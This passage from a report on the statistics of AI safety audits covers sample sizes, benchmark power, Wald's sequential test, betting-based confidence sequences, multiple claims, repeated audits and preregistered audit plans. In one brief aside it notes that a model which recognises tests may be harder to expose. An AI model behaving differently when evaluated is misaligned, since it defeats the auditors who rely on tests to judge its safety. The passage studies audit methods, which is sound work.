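The auditor multiplies the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this likelihood ratio. AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the auditor is trying to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a clean run on AdvBench gives a ratio of 0.073, which divides the odds by almost 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and an auditor who thought both equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%.

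To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

The table gives the results for r = ½, next to the numbers needed to exclude each rate outright.

| Purpose of the clean result | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Exclude the rate with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
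| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The bottom row is for a regulator who starts from even odds and considers a false pass 100 times as bad as a false fail. It also assumes that the tests are independent and that the system never fails. The second assumption is strong, because a system with an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% would get through 915 tests without a failure only about 1% of the time. An auditor therefore shouldn't plan on 915 tests, even though 915 clean results would be convincing. An auditor who allows some failures could distinguish a 0.5% failure rate from a 1% rate by running about 2,000 tests and passing systems with up to 12 failures, at 80% power and a 5% risk of a false pass.

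### Harms too rare to test for

For a fixed budget of N tests, the same formula gives a harm rate below which even a perfect result cannot shift the odds by the required factor:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

With 100,000 tests and a target of halving the odds, the boundary is 1.4 in 100,000, the rate used in the argument that a strict burden of proof can amount to a ban. If the regulator wants to cut the odds a hundredfold, the boundary rises to about 9 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

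Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, since nobody has good estimates of the rates. Stricter grading can also move a category across the boundary. If borderline answers count as harmful, the measured rate goes up and fewer tests are needed, but the claim must then cover borderline answers too.

### One failure against a clean sheet

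People often feel that a single failure tells them more than hundreds of successes. Whether it does depends on how many failures an unsafe system would have produced. One harmful answer in n tests has the likelihood ratio

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]^(n − 1)

In 520 tests of whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. A clean result divides them by only 1.30, so the failure is stronger evidence. The two are equally strong when the higher rate is about

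p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

For 520 tests this comes to 0.13%. Above that rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure. In Kaur's example of a 1% rate, it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale.

In this example, a clean result and a single failure both favor the safer system. An unsafe system with a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures in 520 tests, so seeing only one cuts the odds of the 1% rate almost sevenfold. For a single failure in 520 tests to count against the system but be weaker evidence than a clean result, the higher rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

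The comparison applies only to claims about rates, since a single confirmed failure refutes a claim that allows none.

### Better attacks instead of more prompts

The harm rate in these formulas is not a property of the model alone, because it also depends on how the auditor tries to elicit harm. Kaur therefore replaces the two harm rates with the probability q₁ that the auditor's method succeeds against an unsafe model and the probability q₀ that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n failed attempts, the likelihood ratio is

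Λ₀ = [ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ]^n

Suppose a team of experts would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, so it divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed list of prompts that elicits harm from an unsafe model once in 1,000 tries would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much.

A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough by itself. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of acceptable ones, each failure reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a third. Five failed campaigns reduce those odds by a factor of 7.6, which is less than the reduction from one failure by the more discriminating team. If the team breaks both kinds equally often, its failures provide no information. Readers can't tell these cases apart when developers report only an attack success rate.

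Using skilled attackers requires counting attempts more strictly. An expert who sends 100 prompts and adapts each to the previous answer has made one attempt, not 100. A second independent attempt requires a fresh start with a different person or random seed. The success rates above are invented for illustration. To measure q₁, an auditor needs a reference model known to be dangerous, and a model that recognises tests may be harder to expose than the reference. Measuring q₀ is harder still, because it requires models known to be acceptable. The argument for better attacks is sound, but few auditors could currently quantify the benefit.

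### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied the power calculation to eight public test suites. If a model with a harm rate of 1% improved to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the improvement would range from 15% with XSTest (250 prompts) to 59% with SafetyBench (2,100 questions), and would be 23% with AdvBench. An 80% chance of detection requires about 3,680 prompts for each of the two models, because the auditor has to estimate both rates.

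The suites are more useful for showing that one model's rate is below a limit. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to exclude a rate of 1% after a clean run. None has enough prompts to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with that rate would get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time.

These results depend only on the number of prompts in each suite and on harm rates that Kaur assumed. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The calculation shows what tests of these sizes can establish, but does not rank the suites by quality.

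A published result for Anthropic's Claude 2 shows how even the number of tests can be unclear. The company reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. If each prompt counts as one test, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users.

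### Published claims that a capability is absent

A developer who reports that a model failed at a dangerous task often implies that it can't do the task. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, evaluate that claim with a one-sided test. The null hypothesis, which the developer has to reject, is that the model succeeds at or above a threshold rate. The paper provides exact tests, power curves, and a sequential method that can reduce the number of trials needed. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

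Ruling out a success rate of 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 failed attempts in a row. UK AISI made ten attempts at its simulated network attack. If a model failed all ten attempts at a long hacking task like that one, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, and an attacker with that rate would need only a few tries to succeed. AISI also says that when a model is argued to be safe because it lacks a capability, confidence in that argument should fall as the model's results approach the danger threshold. The number of tests required is also highest near that threshold.

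*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that testing a system only from the outside can't in general establish that it follows a rule in every case, because the system may concentrate all its errors in a small set of inputs that nobody tries. An auditor would need either to test a large part of all possible inputs or to know something about the system's structure that rules out such errors.

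### Claims about compressed models

Developers often compress a language model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They may then describe the loss of quality as "negligible", which is a claim of equivalence. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation.

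The number of questions this kind of claim needs depends on how often the two versions disagree. If they differ on a share d of the questions and the margin is m, Singh's planning formula is

n = [ (1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m ]²

On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, compressed and original models typically differed on 14% of questions, with one right and the other wrong. A margin of 2 percentage points then requires 2,164 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires 8,656, because the inverse-square rule also applies to margins. If the auditor treated the two versions as unrelated samples instead of comparing them question by question, the 2-point margin would require 7,727 questions.

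None of the 16 sources declared a margin in advance, and none released the individual answers for the tasks its claim was about. The audit found little sign that the tests were too small, though five sources reported too little to assess numerically. Ten of the other 11 had enough questions for a 2-point margin. The eleventh, the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 questions and needed 2,010, but this shortfall depends on Singh's estimate of the disagreement rate.

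Singh's numbers are too low for a full equivalence test, though. The formula gives each of the two one-sided tests 80% power, so if the two versions were equally good, both tests would succeed only 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 39% more questions, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU. The ten sources had enough questions to rule out the compressed version being worse by the margin or more, which is probably what matters to users.

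Singh also examined 1,707 public comparisons of compressed and original models on individual tasks, many of them small. In 71%, the data showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference, so an auditor would have to call them inconclusive.

### Twenty claims at once

Suppose the developer makes 20 separate claims, each that fewer than 2% of requests of a certain kind get a harmful answer. The auditor makes 500 attempts for each and passes a claim with 4 or fewer harmful answers. A claim whose true rate is exactly 2% passes 2.8% of the time. If all 20 true rates are 2% and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

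1 − (1 − 0.028)^20 = 43%

With a full 5% risk per claim, it would be 64%. Drug trials with several outcomes have the same problem. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calculates that ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% risk of a false success, give a 22% risk of at least one. Correlation between the outcomes may make this increase smaller.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total risk by the number of claims. With 20 claims and a total risk of 5%, each claim has a risk limit of 0.25%. To pass, the chatbot could then give at most one harmful answer in 500 attempts, and a system with a true harmful-answer rate of 1% would pass 4% of the time instead of 44%. To restore 80% power, the auditor would need about 2,270 attempts per claim instead of 990.

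Other corrections lose less power:

- **Holm:** The auditor starts with the claim that has the strongest evidence and tests it at 5% divided by 20. If it passes, the next claim is tested at 5% divided by 19, and so on until one doesn't pass. This method is valid however the claims are correlated.
- **Hochberg:** The auditor uses the same limits but starts with the weakest evidence. More claims can pass, but the guarantee depends on how the results are correlated.
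- **Fixed sequence:** The auditor tests the claims in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first that doesn't pass. The claims after it get no pass, however strong their evidence.

Whether to correct at all depends on how people will use the verdicts. If the developer can advertise each pass separately, one false pass among 20 can mislead customers, and a correction makes sense. If a release requires all 20 claims to pass, no correction is needed, because a system with even one unsafe rate has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But a good system will also rarely pass them all. With 80% power for each of 20 independent claims, it would do so about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,100 attempts per claim if every true rate is 1%. The FDA rejects relaxing the risk limit for each outcome to make up for the lost power.

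An auditor could also combine the 20 kinds of harm into one measure, such as the share of requests that get any harmful answer. This needs only one test, and the higher combined rate makes it easier to detect a change. But the FDA warns about combined outcomes whose parts differ in importance. If a new version of the chatbot gave fewer rude answers but more instructions for making weapons, its combined rate could fall while it became more dangerous.

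Separate verdicts on 20 unrelated kinds of request require about 20 times as many tests as a single verdict. Wu and colleagues prove that no choice of questions can substantially reduce this number unless the settings being tested are connected. The number falls when the settings overlap enough for the same tests to count towards several of them. An auditor may therefore need far fewer tests to check a chatbot in 20 similar customer-service roles than in 20 languages, where a failure in one may reveal little about the others.

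## Can an auditor keep testing until the result is clear?

An auditor who finds 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts can test more, but can't simply run another batch and apply the same rule again, because every look at the results gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

### Why a second look needs a stricter rule

Suppose the auditor adds 500 attempts to every inconclusive audit. The usual 5% rule for 1,000 attempts is to pass a system with 12 or fewer harmful answers. If the auditor checked the result only at 1,000 attempts, a system with a true harmful-answer rate of 2% would have a 3.8% chance of passing. But when the auditor also checks at 500, the system has a 2.8% chance of passing at that point. These chances overlap because the system could meet the rule at both points, so its overall chance of passing is 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit.

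The risk of a false pass rises each time the auditor checks the result with the option of stopping. If the auditor recalculates the exact upper limit after every attempt and stops as soon as it drops below 2%, the risk of a false pass within 500 attempts is about 12%. This happens because the observed rate drifts above and below the true rate during the test, and the auditor stops only when the observed rate happens to be low.

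According to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, Armitage and colleagues found in 1969 that a nominal 5% error rate grows to 14.2% after five equally spaced looks at the data, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks continuously and never stops is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

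Medical researchers solved the problem of repeated testing by planning their analyses in advance and using a stricter significance limit for each one. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives an example in which ten unadjusted analyses raise the error rate from 5% to nearly 20%, while a limit of 1.07% for each analysis keeps the overall rate at 5%. The trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine had five planned analyses with adjusted limits.

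For the chatbot, one additional look has very little downside. The auditor could pass it if it gave 3 or fewer harmful answers in the first 500 attempts, or 12 or fewer in all 1,000. The total risk of a false pass would then be 4.3%. A chatbot with a true harmful-answer rate of 1% would pass 80% of the time, including about 25% of the time at the first look. The chatbot with 5 harmful answers at the first look would go on to the second and pass if it gave at most 7 more.

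An auditor who has already used the more generous cutoff of 4 at the first look can still bring the total risk down to 4.1% by lowering the second cutoff, at 1,000 attempts, from 12 to 11. This is the idea behind "alpha spending", which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983. The auditor divides a total error allowance of 5% among the looks, and can change their number and timing as long as the results don't influence those changes. The 4.1% figure applies when every inconclusive audit gets the same 500 extra attempts, and is no longer guaranteed if the auditor chooses the size of the extension after seeing the count.

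### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a look after every single attempt. He described it in a restricted report in September 1943, because the US National Defense Research Committee wanted to keep it from the enemy, and could publish it only in 1945. His sequential probability ratio test compares two specific rates. For the chatbot, these could be 2%, which is unsafe, and 1%, which is comfortably safe. After n attempts with k harmful answers, the auditor calculates how many times more probable the results are at 1% than at 2%:

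Λ = (0.01/0.02)^k × (0.99/0.98)^(n − k)

Each harmless answer raises this ratio by about 1%, and each harmful answer halves it. If the auditor tolerates a 5% risk of each kind of error, the rule is:

- pass if Λ reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19
- fail if Λ falls to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19
- otherwise, make another attempt.

A chatbot that never gives a harmful answer passes after 291 attempts. It takes 69 harmless answers to offset each harmful one. With 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts, Λ is 4.8, so the auditor continues. At that point, the chatbot would have passed with 3 or fewer harmful answers and failed with 12 or more. If the next 137 answers are all harmless, it passes.

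By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 850 attempts on average at a true rate of 1% and about 680 at 2%. Both figures are slightly low, because a single harmful answer can push the ratio well past the lower boundary. A fixed design with the same two 5% risks needs about 1,550 attempts, so for a good chatbot Wald's test needs around 45% fewer on average. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar reduction of up to 40% when a dangerous capability is absent. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies Wald's test to AI agents, cites a theorem that no other test with the same error limits needs fewer attempts on average at either of the two chosen rates.

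The saving is an average, and about one in eight audits of a chatbot with a true rate of 1% would take longer than the fixed design. Two auditors who follow the same rule can also stop at very different points by chance. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes this drawback for sequential model evaluation in general.

A bigger problem for safety audits is that a fail doesn't show the developer's claim is false. Wald's test compares how well two rates fit the results, so a fail means only that the chatbot looks more like 2% than 1%. A chatbot with a true rate of 1.9% meets the developer's claim but would fail about 92% of the time. The auditor can reasonably refuse to pass it, but would need a separate test to call the claim false.

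### A bet against the claim that the system is unsafe

Wald's ratio can also be understood as the winnings from a bet. Imagine that the auditor starts with $1 and bets against the claim "this system is unsafe", meaning that its true rate is 2% or more. Every harmless answer multiplies the money by 0.99/0.98, and every harmful answer cuts it in half. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the average result of one round is

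0.98 × (0.99/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

On average, the auditor breaks even on the bet if the true rate is 2% and loses money if it is higher. A large profit is therefore evidence that the system is not unsafe.

This also gives an exact limit on false passes. Suppose 1,000 auditors each start with $1 and make the same bet, each on a different system with a true rate of 2%. Because the bet is fair, they end with at most $1,000 in total on average, no matter how they decide when to stop. So on average, at most 50 of them can stop with $20 or more. An auditor who passes a system only when the money reaches $20 has at most a 5% risk of a false pass, regardless of how often they look or why they stop.

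Statisticians call a betting record of this kind an e-process. By definition, if the claim the auditor is betting against is true, the record's average value is at most 1 no matter when the auditor stops. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. This is useful for audits, which may end early because the developer withdraws access or the money runs out. A pass the auditor has already reached remains valid in either case, and if access resumes, the auditor can continue from the same balance.

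Wald's boundary of 19 is approximate, while the boundary of $20 is exact. Using the exact boundary adds only five attempts for a chatbot that gives no harmful answers, which needs 296 instead of 291. After 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts, the auditor has $4.76, and another 142 harmless answers would bring the balance to $20.

To test for a violation, the auditor makes a second bet against the claim that the true rate is below 2%. Each harmful answer might multiply the money by 0.03/0.02 and each harmless one by 0.97/0.98. This bet makes a profit on average only if the true rate is above 2%. After 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts, about 5 cents of the original dollar would remain. The chatbot passes if the first bet reaches $20 and fails if the second does. The result is inconclusive if neither has.

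The auditor can choose the bets, and the choice affects how quickly a good system passes. A very confident auditor could bet that the chatbot never gives a harmful answer. The money would then grow by a factor of 1/0.98 per clean attempt and reach $20 after 149 of them, the same number as in a fixed test that allows no failures. But the first harmful answer would wipe out the balance. A more careful auditor can divide the dollar among several bets or adjust each bet to the results so far, as long as they place each bet before seeing the next answer.

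### Intervals that stay valid at every look

The auditor can use the same idea to build a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one for each look at the data. The probability that all of the intervals contain the true rate is at least 95%. The auditor makes a separate bet against each candidate rate and removes a candidate from the interval once the bet against it reaches $20. The true rate is removed only if a fair bet against it reaches $20, which happens at most 5% of the time.

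An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only if the auditor looks at the results once, at a planned point. Suppose the auditor instead computes a limit by betting against each candidate rate, predicting half that rate. After 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts, the upper limit is 2.6%, compared with 2.09% for the exact interval with a single planned look. The betting limit is about half a percentage point higher because it stays valid whenever the auditor stops.

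Some other methods charge far more. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a stopping rule for deciding whether a model can answer a particular question reliably enough. The model answers the question repeatedly, and an automatic checker marks each answer as valid or invalid. After n answers, the rule adds a margin to the observed rate of invalid answers and subtracts the same margin from it:

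margin = √( ln(2 × log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the tolerated risk of error. If the upper end is at or below the permitted rate, the question is "feasible". If the lower end is above the permitted rate, it is "infeasible". If neither has happened by the maximum number of answers, it is "undecided" and the system gives no answer.

The three verdicts suit a safety audit, but the margin is too wide. At n = 500 and δ = 5%, it is 7.7 percentage points, so the chatbot's observed rate of 1% would have an upper limit of 8.7%. Separating that rate from a limit of 2% requires a margin of 1 point, which takes about 32,000 attempts.

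| Method | Upper limit after 5 in 500 | Clean attempts needed to pass | Attempts needed if exactly 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact interval, one planned look | 2.09% | 149 | 600 |
| Betting on half the candidate rate | 2.6% | 296 | about 960 |
| Mohandas's margin | 8.7% | about 7,900 | about 32,000 |

The margin is so wide because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the variation of yes/no results at a rate of 50%, where it is greatest. At 1%, the standard error is only a fifth as large, so a method that ignores the difference needs roughly 25 times as many attempts for the same precision. Betting methods do better with rare harms because their winnings depend on the actual probabilities of the results.

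Mohandas tested the rule with a permitted rate of 40%, where this weakness hardly matters, and at most 40 answers per question. After 40 answers the margin is still 26 points, so the rule could never confirm a limit of 2%. The rule classified all the easy questions as feasible, after an average of 9.3 answers, and all the hard ones as infeasible, after an average of 6.1. But at a 40% limit, the printed formula needs at least 17 answers to declare a question feasible and at least 7 to declare it infeasible, so the experiments can't have used it as printed. Mohandas cites earlier work for the claim that the margin is valid every time the auditor checks the results, and does not derive it. As printed, the margin seems to shrink slightly too fast to hold in an unlimited test at rates near 50%, though at 2% it is much wider than necessary.

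### When the auditor goes looking for weak spots

Everything so far assumes that the auditor draws requests from one fixed population. Auditors often follow up on what they find. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a question about medicines, they ask more questions about medicines. The overall share of harmful answers then no longer estimates the rate among ordinary requests.

Zhou and colleagues test two competing hypotheses instead of asking about the average. The "model's null" is that every sufficiently common group of requests meets a minimum score. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will find a group below that minimum within a set number of attempts. In each round, the auditor picks a group, tests one request from it and updates a bet. If the bet against the model's null reaches $20, the auditor has shown that a weak group exists. If the bet against the auditor's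 null reaches $20, the system has passed the audit.

The second bet can begin only once the auditor has used the whole budget. The researchers prove that no valid test can do better than guessing before then, because an auditor who has found no weak group might still find one on the next attempt. The bet then has the same form as the one against the unsafe chatbot, with a minimum of 98% harmless answers and a prediction of 99%.

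In the first experiment, the researchers used 448 difficult science questions to simulate a model that did worse on chemistry. The minimum score was 85%, the budget was 40 questions and the maximum was 250. They ran each simulation 100 times. The best method adjusted its bets as it learned and divided its stake among different starting points, since the auditor might need time to find the weak group. Audits with a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a weak group. An auditor who knew from the start where the problem was could prove it with 15 to 25 questions.

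The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories and fell below the 83% minimum in 11 of them. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. With a maximum of 400 comparisons, some audits in the study ended without either bet having won.

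These small numbers of tests wouldn't be enough for rare harms. With the best possible bet, it takes about 16 tests on average to show that a group with 60% accuracy is below an 85% minimum. Showing that a group with 4% harmful answers is above a 2% limit takes about 380, even if the auditor tests nothing else. The researchers prove that a pass supports a conclusion about the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak group that exists, and they warn against drawing that conclusion when the auditor is weak.

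### Grading fewer answers

Sometimes grading answers takes much more work than collecting them. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a method for such cases that starts with a large pool of questions and a guess, usually from a smaller model, about whether the tested model answers each one correctly. The evaluator then grades only some of the answers, favoring those where the guess is likely to be wrong. To correct for this selection, the method divides the error of each checked guess by the probability of choosing that answer. It then uses the corrected results to bet against every possible value of the model's overall score, and these bets produce a confidence sequence.

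The researchers stopped each evaluation when the 95% interval was 5 percentage points wide. The table gives the median number of graded answers across six pairs of models, with 50 runs each. The baseline uses a standard betting method with random selection and no guesses.

| Test | Size of the pool | Baseline | CELEUS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (whether film reviews are positive) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
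| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

They also examined Cer-Eval, an earlier method that divides the questions into groups and revises the groups as results come in. In a simulation designed to expose the method's weakness, its "95%" intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when the evaluation stopped. The betting methods missed it 2.1% to 3.0% of the time. An auditor therefore needs to check that a method's guarantee covers the procedure as people actually run it.

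For the chatbot, an automatic grader could supply the guesses and people could check a selection of the answers. People would then grade fewer answers, but the chatbot would still have to answer every question in the pool, because the method collects all the answers in advance. An interval 5 percentage points wide is also too wide to be useful for a 2% limit. To extend the result from the pool to all similar questions, *CELEUS* adds a margin based on Hoeffding's inequality. For the smallest pool, this margin is about 0.6 percentage points on each side, even if people grade every answer.

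### Why some audits stay inconclusive

Sequential tests stop early when the true rate is far from the threshold, but they still need many attempts when it is close, because the bet then grows slowly. Even with the best possible bet, the auditor needs about 370 attempts on average to reach $20 at a true rate of 0.5%, 960 at 1%, 4,300 at 1.5% and 28,000 at 1.8%. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) proves for a related betting test that, as the tolerated error α shrinks, the average number of tests can't fall below the logarithm of 1/α divided by the best growth rate. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, similarly concludes that comparing closely matched models may need almost the whole benchmark.

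At a true rate of exactly 2%, both bets are fair, and in most audits neither would ever reach $20, so an auditor without a limit on attempts could go on forever. Every real audit has a limit, so some will end inconclusively. Even Wald's test, which always reaches a result if the auditor can keep testing, would still be undecided after 1,550 attempts for about 13% of chatbots with a true rate of 1%.

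If the limit on attempts is low, checking the results often can make a pass less likely. With a limit of 500, Wald's test passes a chatbot with a true rate of 1% about 30% of the time, compared with 44% for a single check at the end. An auditor who knows that no more than 500 attempts will ever be available should use the single check. A sequential test is better when more attempts may be available and the auditor hopes not to need them.

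The auditor also can't switch to the single-look rule at the last moment. With 4 harmful answers in 500, the bet stands at $9.61, which is inconclusive, although the same count would pass under the single-look rule. An auditor who applies both rules and reports whichever gives a pass has a higher risk of a false pass than either rule allows.

Stopping early can also bias the observed rate, although the confidence sequence remains valid. A chatbot with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of producing 296 harmless answers in a row, and would then pass with an observed rate of 0%. *CELEUS* notes that an estimate that is unbiased at a fixed sample size can be biased when the results determine when testing stops.

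### Ten versions, ten audits

A developer whose chatbot doesn't pass can change it and ask for another audit. Suppose the changes make no difference and the true rate stays at 2%. With 500 new attempts for each version and a cutoff of 4 harmful answers, any one version passes 2.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten passes is

1 − (1 − 0.028)^10 = 25%

Under simple acceptance, it would be 99.8%. Using a sequential test within each audit doesn't solve the problem, because the test starts over with every new audit.

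To correct for this, the auditor has to count every audit, including those that ended in a fail, an inconclusive result or no report. For ten audits and a total risk of 5%, the Bonferroni correction limits the risk of a false pass to 0.5% per audit, so a version passes if it gives at most 2 harmful answers in 500 attempts. The chance of at least one false pass drops to 2.6%. But a version with a true rate of 1% passes 12% of the time instead of 44%. To give that version an 80% chance of passing, each audit needs about 1,980 attempts, compared with 990 without the correction.

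Often nobody knows how many versions there will be. The auditor can then divide a single dollar among all future audits, giving the kth version a stake of 1/(k(k + 1)). The first version gets 50 cents, the second about 17 cents and the tenth just under 1 cent. Since the stakes never add up to more than $1, the chance that any unsafe version ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The tenth version's stake has to grow 2,200-fold to reach $20, but because winnings grow exponentially, it would pass after 759 clean attempts, compared with 296 for a version that starts with a whole dollar.

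If the auditor carried one balance over from version to version and it reached $20, this would show only that at least one version met the limit, not which one.

A developer that has really improved its chatbot may object that the stricter cutoff penalizes it for earlier failures. The objection is partly fair, since a version with a true rate of 0.5% passes 54% of the time under that cutoff instead of 89%. But if the developer releases the first version that passes, the public is exposed to the risk of a false pass across the whole series of audits. Running more attempts on the improved version is a better remedy than ignoring the earlier audits, which the developer may have a commercial reason to leave out.

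Repeated approval can also let a system get steadily worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this problem, called bio-creep, in medical software. If each new version only has to be less than 1 percentage point worse than the one before, a chatbot could go from 1% harmful answers to nearly 11% in ten updates. The study counts such approvals as errors and proposes limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a window of time. A long window gives strong protection but slows approval, while a very short one can let errors build up over the years.

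The fixed 2% limit protects the chatbot against this kind of drift because every version has to meet the same standard, but it doesn't stop a developer from tuning each version to the results of the last audit. According to the medical study, bio-creep is especially likely when developers can see earlier results while making changes. If an auditor reuses the same 500 requests, the tenth version may handle those requests very well but handle similar ones no better than earlier versions did.

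## What should be agreed before testing begins?

A chatbot that gives 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts passes under some reasonable rules and not under others, so an auditor who picks the rule after seeing the count also picks the verdict. The auditor and the developer can prevent this by agreeing on the rule and recording it before anyone sees a result, as accredited laboratories do with their customers. The rule has to cover more than the maximum number of harmful answers allowed, because smaller decisions can change the verdict just as easily.

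### What the plan has to fix

The table lists the decisions for the chatbot audit. The last column assumes 500 attempts and the three-way rule, under which 4 or fewer harmful answers count as a pass and 5 as inconclusive.

| Decision | Example for the chatbot | How a later change could alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| System | One named version with its usual filters and settings | A stricter filter, added halfway through, could block the last few harmful answers |
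| Population of cases | Random sample of real customer requests on a listed topic | Requests from skilled attackers would probably get more harmful answers |
| Metric | Share of attempts that get a harmful answer | 5 harmful answers from five of 50 scenarios are 1% of answers but 10% of scenarios |
| Grader | A named model with fixed instructions, plus human review of every flag | If the reviewers overrule one of 5 flags, the chatbot passes |
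| Threshold | 2% | With a threshold of 2.5%, 5 harmful answers are a pass |
| Margin | None, because the limit is fixed | If two versions each give 5 harmful answers, the new one misses a margin of 1 point but meets one of 1.5 |
| Interval method | Exact | With the normal approximation, 5 harmful answers are a pass |
| Error rates | 5% for a false pass and 5% for a false fail | With 10%, 5 harmful answers are a pass |
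| Sample size or stopping rule | 500 attempts and one look | Stopping as soon as the upper limit drops below 2% raises the risk of a false pass to about 12% |
| Exclusions | None after grading | Dropping one harmful answer as "off topic" leaves 4 in 499, a pass |

The plan also needs a rule for invalid runs. Suppose 50 of the 500 attempts return no answer, and 4 of the 450 answers are harmful. If the auditor counts blanks as harmless, the result is 4 in 500, and the chatbot passes. If the auditor leaves them out, the result is 4 in 450. A chatbot at the threshold would do at least that well 5.3% of the time, so the audit is inconclusive. If the auditor counts blanks as harmful, the result is 54 in 500, and the chatbot fails.

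In Gringras's experiment with scaffolds, the ReAct scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score by 1.6 percentage points when he counted unreadable multiple-choice answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when he left them out. He suggests reporting both figures. He also had to discard 2,000 records because the service had run a different Gemini model than the one he had chosen. No plan can list every such accident, but the parties can agree in advance on who decides whether a run is invalid. That person shouldn't know whether the answer was harmful.

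Some faults cannot be detected from the published numbers. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds, all found in their own software for checking safety benchmarks. On one benchmark, the software could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest as incorrect. The researchers introduced another fault while fixing an earlier one.

The study's remedy is a fixed list of six checks that a result must pass before anyone treats it as confirmed. None of its ten combinations of model and benchmark passed, but none could have, because two of the checks were still only proposals. The study covers just two small models, but the faults it found are a good reason for an auditor to try out the whole procedure first, on requests that won't count. The plan could require the auditor to include some known harmful answers in this trial and see how many the grader catches.

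### How much difference the choices make

When other teams repeated their experiments, psychologists learned how unreliable results can be if researchers are free to change their plans along the way. In a large project published in 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. One response was preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that AI research needs preregistration even more. Running another version of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try hundreds and report one.

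She illustrates this with anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. She simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on language models, varying the model, the system prompt, the questions, the treatment of outliers and other details. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that showed anchoring and presented them as proof that the effect is robust.

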